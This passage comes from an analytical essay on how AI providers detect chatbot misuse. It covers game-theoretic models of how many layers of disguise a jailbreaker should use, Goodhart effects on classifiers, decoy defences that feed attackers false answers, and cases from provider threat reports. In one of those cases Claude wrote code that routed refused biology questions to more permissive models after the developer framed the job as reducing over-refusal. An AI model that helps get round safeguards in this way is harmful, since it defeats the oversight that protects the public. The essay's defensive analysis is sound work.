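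If the 15 models are equally likely, identifying one with certainty takes 3.9 bits of information. By Fano's inequality, a method that is right 90% of the time must provide at least 3.1 of those bits. The same experiment provides no information about whether a user means harm, because every run was an attack and intent was never uncertain. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that such traces might also expose an attacker's objectives, but they did not test this.

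The tools someone uses are evidence of intent only to the extent that attackers and honest users choose different ones. Collecting passwords from the decoy is better evidence, because few people other than attackers and authorised testers have any reason to do it.

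## How far does it pay an attacker to disguise a request?

Disguising a request can make the answer less useful to the attacker. On the service that forbids baking, a user who asks for a fairy tale in verse might get past the filter but receive a poem with no oven temperature in it. The base game leaves out this loss. In the extended game of Wu and colleagues, answers lose value as the disguise gets deeper, so the attacker has to decide how many layers to add.

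### Why some depth is best

Under Assumption B.1, the answer an attacker gets for intent i in a disguise s with k layers is worth

u(i, s) = u₀(i) × g(k),

where u₀(i) is the value of an answer to the plain request, between 0 and 1, and g(k) is the fraction of that value left after k layers. The fraction is 1 with no disguise, never rises, and approaches 0 as layers accumulate. The attacker's expected payoff also depends on a(i, s), the chance that the defence stops the request:

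U(k) = u₀(i) × g(k) × (1 − a(i, s)).

Proposition B.4 says that some finite number of layers, k*, gives the highest payoff. The proof is short. The chance of getting through can't exceed 1, so the payoff can't exceed u₀(i) × g(k). This ceiling sinks towards 0, so beyond some depth it lies below a payoff that the attacker could already get with fewer layers. That leaves a finite list of depths, and a finite list has a largest entry. (If the defence stops everything at every depth, all payoffs are 0 and any depth will do.)

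If the list of skills is fixed, the conclusion holds without the assumption. An attacker with ten styles to choose from can layer at most ten, so there are only eleven depths to compare, including zero.

In an invented example, the defence stops 90% of plain requests, and each layer of disguise cuts that rate by 30%, so it stops a share 0.9 × 0.7^k of requests with k layers. The last two columns show the payoff if each layer leaves an answer with 80% and 95% of its value, respectively.

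| Layers, k | Requests stopped | Payoff, 80% kept | Payoff, 95% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 63% | 0.296 | 0.352 |
| 2 | 44% | 0.358 | 0.504 |
| 3 | 31% | 0.354 | 0.593 |
| 4 | 22% | 0.321 | 0.638 |
| 5 | 15% | 0.278 | 0.657 |
| 6 | 11% | 0.234 | 0.657 |
| 7 | 7% | 0.194 | 0.647 |

With the same defence, the best depth is two layers in one case and six in the other, though six is only slightly better than five. If answers kept 99% of their value, the best depth would be ten. If the defence stopped only 10% of plain requests, the attacker would do best with no disguise at all. The proposition therefore guarantees a finite best depth but does not determine what it is. Wu and colleagues deliberately allow g(k) to fall arbitrarily slowly, because better models may make it easier to extract the useful part of a disguised answer.

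### How much usefulness a disguise costs

The experiments by Wu and colleagues give a hint about g(k), although the researchers don't point it out. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average helpfulness of GPT-3.5's successful answers (the JR score divided by the binary score) fell by about 5%, from 1.62 with one layer to 1.54 with two. This evidence is weak because rounding in the published scores alone would allow a fall of anywhere from 2% to 8%, and the two averages cover different sets of successful attempts.

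The same calculation casts doubt on the assumption that usefulness depends only on the number of layers. With a single layer, successful answers averaged 1.3 for usefulness when the attacker had two styles to choose from and 1.65 when it had five. The choice of style seems to have mattered more than adding another layer.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) named the loss of usefulness that comes with getting past a model's safeguards. To measure it, the researchers trained models to refuse harmless questions in subjects such as biology and mathematics, where correct answers are easy to check, and then attacked those models. They found widespread losses, which supports the direction of Assumption B.1.

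Newer models lose much less capability when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, with five biology benchmarks. More capable models lost less, and Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort lost very little under nearly all the attacks. Losses tended to persist on tasks that need a lot of reasoning, and they looked substantial in a preliminary test of agents. The study covers one family of models and harmless questions, and it measures the loss from whole jailbreaks, so it doesn't show how g(k) falls with each added layer. Still, if losses from layered disguises shrink too, the best depth of disguise increases with each generation of models, and it increases more for a simple factual question than for one that needs long reasoning.

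Wu and colleagues conclude from Proposition B.4 that monitoring and testing should concentrate on moderate disguises, because extreme ones are self-defeating. This is a reasonable way to choose what to test first, but a weak plan for defence, even under the model's own assumptions. Suppose the defender in the example raises detection to 90% for requests with exactly two layers of disguise. The attacker in the 80% column then adds a third layer and gets 0.354 instead of 0.358, a loss of 1%. If the defender covered every depth up to three, that attacker would lose 10%, and the attacker in the 95% column would lose nothing.

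Slowing the drop in detection with depth would help more. If each layer cut the detection rate by 10% instead of 30%, the attacker's best payoff would fall from 0.358 to 0.176 in one column and from 0.657 to 0.411 in the other. The best depths would increase to three and ten, but the attacker would be worse off at every depth above zero.

The payoff also counts only one attempt. Wu and colleagues point out that an attacker can combine answers from several attempts, which slows the loss of usefulness. But repeated attempts also reduce the need for disguise. If an attacker could make twenty independent attempts and needed only one success, the best depth would fall from two layers to none in the 80% column and from six to one in the 95% column. Real attempts are far from independent, because a filter that stops a sentence once will probably stop it again, and a run of refusals is a warning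 sign.

### When people respond to a score

So far the defender has always treated a given disguise the same way. In practice, a defender adjusts its rule after watching how people behave, and people then adjust to the new rule. As a result, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure, which economists call Goodhart's law.

In the model in *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), each person has a natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and a gaming ability, which is how easily they can improve on that action. An observer sees only the final action. As the stakes rise, the final action reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

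A companion paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), has a version simple enough to calculate by hand. The observed action is

x = η + m × β × γ,

where η is the natural action, γ is gaming ability, m is how easy the data are to manipulate, and β is how strongly the decision depends on x. For a chatbot, x could be how innocent a conversation looks to a classifier, η how innocent it would look if the user wrote without thinking about the filter, and β how much the service's treatment of the user depends on the score.

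If everyone had the same gaming ability, the service could subtract the same amount from every score and lose no information. Gaming does harm because people differ in this ability, so a toxicologist who writes bluntly can score worse than a poisoner who has practised. The next table shows how much information x gives about natural scores and about gaming ability as the pressure to game, m × β, increases. It assumes that the two are independent and normally distributed with equal variance.

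| Pressure, m × β | Bits about the natural score | Bits about gaming ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.16 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 1.16 |

The total rises at both ends of the table, so x hasn't become random. It has become a good measure of the wrong thing.

Frankel and Kartik then ask how strongly a decision-maker should rely on such data. With m = 1, ignoring the data gives an average squared error of 1 in judging the natural score. A naive decision-maker who measures people before they start gaming would set β at 1. Once people respond, the error is 1, as bad as ignoring the data. A decision-maker who keeps re-estimating settles at β = 0.68, with an error of 0.32. Committing in advance to β = 0.59 cuts the error to 0.29, because people game less when they gain less from it.

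That commitment is hard to keep because, with β at 0.59, people game so little that the new data would justify a weight of 0.74. A designer who raises the weight in response ends up back at 0.68. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) considers an intermediary who passes on only a combined score. The decision-maker can't overreact to details it never receives, so coarser information can lead to better predictions. In a chatbot company, the team that decides on refusals might see a coarse risk band instead of the classifier's exact score.

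The model fits misuse monitoring only loosely. Even the natural score is just a proxy for intent. Squared error treats overestimates and underestimates alike, but for a service, attackers are rare and the two errors have very unequal consequences. Gaming in the model takes effort but doesn't spoil what the person gets, whereas disguising a request can ruin the attacker's answer.

Higher stakes can also make a signal more informative. In *Stakes and Signals*, Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024) studied a Brazilian school exam that became the entrance exam for elite universities at different times in different states. When the stakes rose, the gap in average scores between private and public schools widened by about 10%, with especially large gains for students at private schools whose curricula were built around exam preparation. Yet the correlation between scores and later results at university, such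 as graduation, rose by roughly 10% to 30%. Preparing for the exam apparently drew on abilities that also helped at university.

In slides from 2020, Frankel and Kartik note that their advice reverses if the decision-maker wants to learn about gaming ability itself. The decision-maker should then respond more strongly to the data. Whether this applies to misuse monitoring depends on who does the gaming. If attackers rework their requests much more than honest users do, signs of reworking are evidence of intent, just as a rare style of disguise can be. That evidence disappears if honest users learn the same tricks because the filter keeps refusing their requests.

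Making a metric partly harder to game can even increase gaming. According to *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, this happens when most of the metric's variation comes from gaming and rewards depend on the score itself, as with credit terms, because people's trust in the metric rises faster than its exposure to gaming falls. It never happens when a fixed number of places go to those who rank highest. A service that relaxes its limits as a user's score improves resembles the credit terms, while a review team that reads the hundred most suspicious conversations each day resembles the contest for places. These comparisons go beyond the paper, which is about markets.

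### When the lie leaves a trace

In the muddled-information model, gaming changes the score but produces no separate evidence that gaming took place. Pawlick and colleagues study the opposite case, in which a detector may raise an alarm when a message is deceptive. They interpret the detector either as a tool or as the liar's own tendency to give clues, such as the lack of concrete and spatial detail in fake product reviews. On the service that forbids baking, a clue might be a request for a fairy tale in which the baker weighs every ingredient in grams.

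If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and attackers write like everyone else, a defender should act on an alarm only when the base rate of deceivers is above f/(t + f), where t is the detector's true-positive rate and f its false-positive rate. For the running example's classifier, the threshold is 1.1%, far above the base rate of 0.1%, so this defender should ignore the alarm. An attacker who knows this has no reason to disguise anything, since each layer would reduce usefulness and gain nothing. Disguise is worthwhile only if the defender cares much more about misuse than about wrongly refusing people.

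In the paper's case study, the network's defender does the deceiving, by making decoy machines called honeypots look busy. The attacker has a detector that spots faked activity 90% of the time and wrongly suspects a real machine 30% of the time. With the payoffs in the study, the attacker should ignore the detector and attack as long as decoys make up less than 19% of the machines.

A deceiver can sometimes gain from being easier to catch. If a defender makes a tenth of the machines decoys, an attacker with a poor decoy detector ignores it and attacks every machine. An attacker with a better detector sometimes withdraws because of it, which spares some real machines. Something similar could happen with a chatbot, where the attacker is the deceiver. A company with a useless filter might refuse every question about viruses, so attackers asking about them would get nothing. If a new filter caught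 90% of those attackers at a false-positive rate of 1%, the company could allow questions about viruses again. Virologists would gain most, but one attacker in ten would now get through.

The game's other assumptions fit a chatbot less well. In the game, every sender wants to be misjudged, the detector's error rates stay the same however carefully the sender lies, and the sender loses nothing by lying. Pawlick and colleagues contrast it with a model by the economist Navin Kartik, in which senders lose something by lying but can't be detected. An attacker who disguises a request both loses something and can be detected, and the number of layers affects both the loss and the chance of detection.

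One of their numerical findings would be bad advice for a service where misuse is rare. They find that, for a given gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates, the receiver does best when the detector misses deceivers at the same rate as it wrongly suspects honest senders. With the running example's gap of 89 points, the true-positive rate would be 94.5% and the false-positive rate 5.5%. In 100,000 conversations, the detector would catch four or five more cases of misuse than in the running example, but flag about 4,500 more innocent users.

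### Leading the attacker to a false weak point

Wu and colleagues propose that a chatbot's defender should also use deception. Their attacker probes the system to find which disguise works best. The defender can mislead the attacker by accepting some harmful requests and returning harmless, uninformative answers, so that a disguise it already guards against well appears to work. Once the attacker settles on that disguise, the defender needs to guard only against it.

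In the base game, the defender has to spread its effort over every disguise of an intent, but against a misled attacker, one unit of effort covers one intent completely. The defender therefore covers the most likely intents one by one until the budget c runs out. By Theorem 3.4, the share of attacks that succeed is

J_M* = 1 − (the sum of the c largest values of p(i)),

with any leftover fraction of a unit going to the next intent on the list. The number of disguises has dropped out of the formula. With five equally likely intents, ten skills and a budget of 3, the results are:

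| | Ordinary defence | Misled attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed, one layer | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Attacks that succeed, three layers | 0.995 | 0.40 |
| Effort to stop every attack, one layer | 50 units | 5 units |
| Effort to stop every attack, three layers | 600 units | 5 units |

By Theorem 3.5, misleading the attacker never leaves the defender worse off than the ordinary defence would. In the ordinary equilibrium, the defender uses the whole budget to partly cover the most likely intent. Against a misled attacker, the defender could get the same cover with a fraction of the budget and use the rest for more cover. Wu and colleagues call the defence "provably optimal", which is true for a misled attacker because no other plan stops more attacks with the same budget.

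These results assume that the attacker believes what the defender shows it. An attacker who suspects a trap can ignore its probes and choose a disguise at random. In the one-layer example, it then hits a guarded combination of intent and disguise 6% of the time, so 94% of its attacks succeed, the same as against the ordinary defence. An attacker who works out which disguises are decoys succeeds every time. The drop in the attacker's success rate from 94% to 40% therefore depends entirely on the attacker trusting its probes.

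How long that trust would last depends on what the attacker checks. When probing, the attacker in the experiments looked only at refusal rates, so polite nonsense would fool it. An attacker who also rated the answers for usefulness would notice that they were empty, but would find it harder to spot answers that were detailed, plausible and wrong. Some false answers are still easy to expose, such as a program that fails when the attacker runs it.

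### What the experiment tested

Wu and colleagues report that the defence cut the attacker's binary score by 40% to 71% on their four main target models. The table adds two newer models, tested on the same harmful requests, and includes a calculation of how much of each score remained.

| Target model | Original score | Reported drop | Score left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.25 | 68% | 0.08 |
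| Vicuna | 0.21 | 52% | 0.10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.45 | 71% | 0.13 |
| GPT-4 | 0.52 | 40% | 0.31 |
| Llama 4 | 0.41 | 66% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.48 | 60% | 0.19 |

To get these figures, the researchers forced the attacker to use the combinations of intent and style that the target had defended best during probing. No system returned a misleading answer, so the experiment didn't test whether an attacker would be deceived. The drops measure how much an attacker would lose if the deception worked perfectly.

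The experiment also left the defence at the false weak points as it was, although the theory requires strengthening it. Nearly a third of the attempts on GPT-4 still got a helpful answer past the filter. A defender who carried out the whole plan might do better than these figures if they could concentrate their effort as the game assumes, or much worse if attackers realised the weak points were false.

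### Honest users who get false answers

The game has no honest users, so the defender can deceive without harming any. On a real service, the defender would have to use the same imperfect proxies as before to decide who gets misleading answers. If the service in the running example misled every user it flagged, 90 attackers and 999 innocent people in every 100,000 conversations would get bad answers.

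A bad answer can do more damage than a refusal. A nurse who is refused an answer about a painkiller knows to look it up elsewhere, but one who gets a plausible wrong dose may use it. Wu and colleagues suggest that the fabricated answers could resemble hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce by accident. Attackers would then find the fabricated answers harder to recognise, but honest users would also have no sign that the service had made a decision about them, so they would not know there was anything to appeal.

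Refusing every flagged conversation was worthwhile if missing one case of misuse was at least 11 times as bad as refusing one innocent user. If misleading an innocent user is ten times as bad as refusing one, the ratio rises to 111 for giving false answers instead. Vague answers would do less harm than false ones, but an attacker would recognise them more easily.

Honeypots largely avoid this problem because legitimate users have no reason to visit them. Pawlick and colleagues define honeypots by that feature and treat any activity on one as evidence of a break-in. But honest people also ask for particular styles of writing. If the false weak point is a request for a poem, people who like poems will find it too.

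## What can providers do when the signal is weak?

A company that runs an AI model can judge intent from more than the text. It can also look at who holds an account, how they pay and connect, and which other accounts behave the same way. If the intent is still unclear, the company can restrict what the model gives every user.

### How a provider looks for misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One case shows how the stages of monitoring work together. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that would help the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread and evade immunity. Such work could help in designing either vaccines or weapons, so the subject alone didn't reveal the applicants' purpose. Anthropic's staff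 were also worried because the researchers appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute.

The classifier had already blocked every exchange about the application, so a system that only filtered messages would have done nothing more. Staff investigated further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed other AI companies and the authorities. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities.

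Even the company can't easily know the error rates of this whole process. The 0.5% rate of wrong refusals that Wybitul cites covers only Anthropic's automatic filters and only honest users. To calculate a catch rate for real misuse, a provider would need to know how much misuse it had missed. It can measure how often it catches its own testers, but real attackers may use other disguises.

Some signs also become less useful even when no one disguises them. Investigators used to treat a technically sophisticated attack as evidence of a well-funded group, often a state. Anthropic says this no longer works, because AI now lets individuals run attacks that recently required a skilled team.

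### Reports to the boss

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that they used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. But according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they mostly used it to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them produce campaign material.

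Asking for help with a report for one's manager is an ordinary request, but these reports were revealing because the operators had no reason to hide the campaign from their managers. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes other accounts that asked ChatGPT to polish work reports, which disclosed the operation's security considerations.

A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau made the same mistake with Claude. The manager asked it to write price enquiries and tender documents and to search for suppliers, requests that Anthropic calls "individually mundane". The emails to suppliers concealed who would use the goods. But the manager also had Claude write briefings for a director, which openly described the plan as a way around European trade controls. Splitting a task into small requests hides its aim only if the attacker never asks for help describing the whole plan.

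Such reports are better evidence of what people want than of what they have done. OpenAI warns that the Russian operators claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with. Attackers can also easily avoid leaving this evidence by writing their reports without a chatbot, and each published case gives them another reason to do so.

### Suspicious accounts with innocent messages

Distillation is training one model on another's outputs. AI companies often distill their own models, but Anthropic forbids others to distill Claude without permission. Messages sent for distillation can look like any programmer's, so Anthropic searches for groups of accounts that share signs of false identities or connect through the same proxy services, which hide users' locations. It also uses classifiers to detect attempts to extract Claude's reasoning.

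Counting messages per account would have exposed some of these campaigns but not others. The last column below divides Anthropic's totals for four Chinese companies by the number of accounts and days, assuming every account was active throughout.

| Company | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | peak day | about 860 |
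| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 days | about 13 |
| Moonshot | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | about 6 |

An account that sends 860 requests a day stands out because few people send that many. Many people send six, so accounts like Moonshot's look suspicious only when a provider can tell that thousands of them belong to the same operation.

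Many of the messages were innocent as well. Anthropic reports that Moonshot silently forwarded requests from its customers to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi. Moonshot's intent could therefore be inferred only from the account, because the text of the messages reflected what the customers wanted. A monitor that read every message correctly could have cleared them all. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check its attributions from what it has published.

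In another case, an app studio in China used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, these personas talked to at least 25,000 users. The studio had told the users they were meeting humans. Its instructions to Claude read like ordinary role-play, and no single conversation showed the deception or how the studio made money from it. Here too, most of the accounts had links to proxy networks, which makes them easier to find through Anthropic's general checks on account abuse.

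A proxy connection shows that a user is hiding their location, but people in unsupported countries may do this for harmless reasons. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### The cases that nobody reports

Threat reports contain only what companies caught and chose to publish, and Anthropic presents its cases as the most notable ones, not as typical misuse. This selection makes attackers look more careless than they are. Suppose a provider catches 40 of 50 careless operations and 3 of 50 careful ones. Careless operations would make up 93% of a report on the 43 it caught, but only 18% of the 57 it missed.

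Some cases become public in other ways. Brown and colleagues cite the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but he had not asked how to build a bomb.

Anthropic regards openly stated malice as a sign of an unsophisticated attacker. In the hardest cases, even an honest account of the user's aims might not help. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought their work was basic or defensive science. Even a chatbot that knew such a researcher's intentions would find nothing alarming in them. For the same reason, Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in its biology cases meant harm.

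### Estimating how much misuse there is

A provider can't simply count its flags to find out how common misuse is, because most flags are false. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they screen people for a disease with an imperfect test, and Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a standard correction in 1978. Let A be the share of conversations that the monitor flags, B the base rate, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate. Every flag falls either on misuse or on a benign conversation, so

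A = B × t + (1 − B) × f.

Solving for B gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

B = (A − f) / (t − f).

Before any disguise, the classifier in the running example flags 1.089% of conversations. With a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the formula gives the correct base rate, 0.1%. Disguise then cuts the true-positive rate to 30%, and the share of flagged conversations falls to 1.029%. A defender who still believes that the classifier catches 90% of misuse now calculates

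B = (1.029% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.033%.

Misuse seems to have fallen by two thirds, although the actual amount hasn't changed. The defender could easily credit its own safeguards for the apparent drop, when attackers have just disguised their misuse successfully.

The same flags fit very different amounts of misuse, depending on how much the defender thinks it catches:

| Assumed true-positive rate | Estimated base rate of misuse |
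|---|---|
| 100% | 0.029% |
| 90% | 0.033% |
| 30% | 0.10% |
| 5% | 0.73% |
| 2% | 2.9% |

The first row is a minimum, because no monitor can catch more than 100% of misuse. The flags give no useful maximum, since the estimate grows without limit as the assumed true-positive rate approaches the false-positive rate.

The defender's mistake hardly affects what it should do with flagged conversations. It estimates that about 29 flags in every 100,000 conversations are correct, and the true number is 30. But it estimates that it misses only about three cases of misuse, when it actually misses 70. A provider that relied on that estimate would see little reason to look for attackers outside the flagged conversations.

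Errors in the assumed false-positive rate matter even more. If the provider thought the rate was 0.97% instead of 1%, its estimate of misuse would double to 0.066%. If it thought the rate was 1.03%, the estimate would be slightly below zero. A provider would need about 3.8 million conversations known to be benign to measure the rate to within 0.01 percentage points. Chance alone can also easily shift the number of flags among 100,000 conversations by 60 either way, while the surplus from misuse is only 29.

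Finding the current true-positive rate is harder still. A provider could have people read a random sample of unflagged conversations. In the disguised example, about one in 1,400 of these is misuse, so they would need to read about 4,200 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. They would still miss attackers whose messages look the same as an honest user's.

### Assuming the worst about frequency

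Wu and colleagues suggest a simpler precaution, which is to treat the observed frequency of each intent as a lower bound and raise it. Their Proposition B.6 concerns a fixed defence policy π. If L(i, π) is the expected loss from intent i under that policy, the overall risk is

risk = the sum over all intents i of p(i) × L(i, π).

If the defender replaces each p(i) with a number that is at least as large, the calculated risk can't fall, because no loss is negative. The estimate therefore errs on the safe side.

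However, the new numbers are better understood as weights that express how much the defender cares. They can't be probabilities, because the true probabilities already add up to 1, and raising any of them without lowering others pushes the total above 1. Tripling the weight on misuse affects a decision in the same way as judging each missed case to be three times as bad. In the undisguised example, blocking every flagged conversation then becomes worthwhile if missing one case is about four times as bad as refusing one innocent user, instead of 11 times.

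If the defender uses real probabilities and counts honest users too, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose a service refuses everybody, and each refusal of an honest user counts as a loss of 1. With misuse at 0.1% of traffic, the average loss is 0.999. If the defender cautiously raises its estimate of misuse to 0.3%, the share of honest users has to fall, and the calculated loss drops to 0.997, which makes the harshest possible policy look slightly better than it is.

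The proposition also doesn't determine how far to raise each frequency. In the disguised example the right factor is about three, but the defender would need to know that its true-positive rate had fallen to 30% to work that out. An observed frequency can also be too high. The raw share of flagged conversations, 1.029%, is about ten times the true rate of misuse, so a defender who treated it as a lower bound would greatly overestimate the danger.

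The large loss from a rare but severe harm is a good reason to give it priority. Wu and colleagues think the result justifies that priority, but the inequality would hold just as well for a defender who inflated the frequency of trivial offences.

### Keeping records for longer

Investigators can review only what the provider has kept. Anthropic considers data retention necessary to offer advanced biology safely. The chikungunya platform used a service with zero data retention, meaning nobody stores the content of requests. After the bans, its users kept reaching Claude through companies with such arrangements.

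Logs from one company may not be enough, because attackers use several companies' models. The dating-app studio used Claude to write the conversations, and other companies' models to suggest replies for its human workers and make profile pictures. Companies can compensate by sharing what they find. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) credits a report by Anthropic with helping OpenAI connect two influence operations to one actor.

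Most of the people in the records have done nothing wrong. Reviewers who read every flagged conversation in the running example would read the private messages of 999 innocent people to find 90 cases of misuse, or only 30 once attackers disguise their requests. In the distillation cases, Anthropic's investigators also found personal details and working passwords in requests that other companies had forwarded. Some of this material came from people who had never chosen to use Claude.

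Stored logs can also leak, or a government can demand them, so a hospital or law firm may be unable to use a service that keeps everything. La Malfa and colleagues proved that a monitor can sometimes work from a compact summary of the past, which would reveal less. But an investigator who has to explain a ban or decide an appeal will still want the original messages.

### Checking who is asking

In two of Anthropic's biology cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, and the classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic had designed the classifier to stop novices from obtaining known biological weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds that might become medicines or poisons. The company concludes that it can't reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use work, and that the only safe way to offer help with advanced biology is through programmes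 for trusted users. Wybitul argues for the same kind of solution.

Vetting can work where a better classifier can't, because it adds evidence from outside the conversation. Anyone can claim to be a nurse in a message, but forging a licence takes more effort. Sun and colleagues' result about unlinked accounts doesn't cover independent proof of identity.

Suppose 100,000 people want a risky capability and 100 of them would misuse it. A vetting programme that keeps out 95% of the attackers and 20% of the honest applicants would admit five attackers and 79,920 honest users. It would stop 95 attackers, compared with 30 for a service that blocks every conversation flagged by the weakened classifier. But it would turn away 210 honest people for each attacker it stops, compared with 33 for the blocking service. These figures are invented, but a check strict enough to stop most attackers will probably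 also stop some students, independent researchers and people from small laboratories.

Monitoring vetted users is harder because vetting has made misuse rarer among them. Even if the classifier again catches 90% of misuse at a false-positive rate of 1%, only about one flag in 180 is now correct. A provider that suspends trusted users after a single flag would therefore lose much of the benefit of vetting them.

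Vetting everyone would also mean collecting identity documents from many people who will never do anything risky. Anthropic can instead require proof of identity when its systems detect signs of abuse, such as resale of access or use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that don't provide it. This protects most users' privacy, but whether an attacker has to show a document again depends on a noisy signal.

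Criminals can also gain access to a verified account. A group that Anthropic links to ShinyHunters stole a company's API key, which works like a password for programs that call the model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Credentials also don't establish intent. The people in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists, so a check that required only a scientific job might have admitted them. The two toxin researchers lost their accounts because of where they were. A rule based on location is easier to apply than a judgment of intent, but it also shuts out cancer researchers in the same country.

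### Giving everyone less

A provider can also restrict a subject for everyone, regardless of who is asking or why. Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model with filters on a wide range of dual-use biology. In one case from 2026, a researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Because of filters on the stronger models, the researcher could use only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest. Anthropic estimates that these gave little more than clerical help with study design and data analysis. The company was assessing its own safeguards, but its estimate agrees with earlier tests in which models of that generation were poor at expert biology.

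This approach requires no identity documents and no conclusion about the researcher's motives. However, scientists who do the same kind of research to help recognise a natural pandemic strain early also get the weaker models.

Restrictions on one model also push people towards others. The developer of the chikungunya platform set it up so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models from other companies. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer presented the job as a way to reduce excessive refusals. Zhipu gave up on extracting hacking skills from Fable and turned to an older Claude model and another US company's model, where it expected weaker safeguards. How much a restriction achieves therefore depends on what the next-best model will help with.

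Providers can also make answers less useful to copy. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, so that stolen transcripts are less useful for training a rival model. Glukhov and colleagues' limit on leakage works on the same principle. With only a summary, honest users also have less detail for checking how Claude reached an answer.

### Removing dangerous training material

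A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, for instance by removing texts about hacking from its training data. This doesn't reduce users' privacy, and it still has an effect when people run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't read logs or ban accounts. But a security engineer who tests an employer's network gets the same weakened model as a criminal, even if the developer has vetted the engineer.

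Removing the texts may also leave much of the ability in place. Anthropic found in its research on distillation that models trained on a stronger model's answers can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when those answers contain little about either subject. If general skill at programming and reasoning is enough to work out an attack, a developer can remove that ability only by making the model worse at ordinary work.
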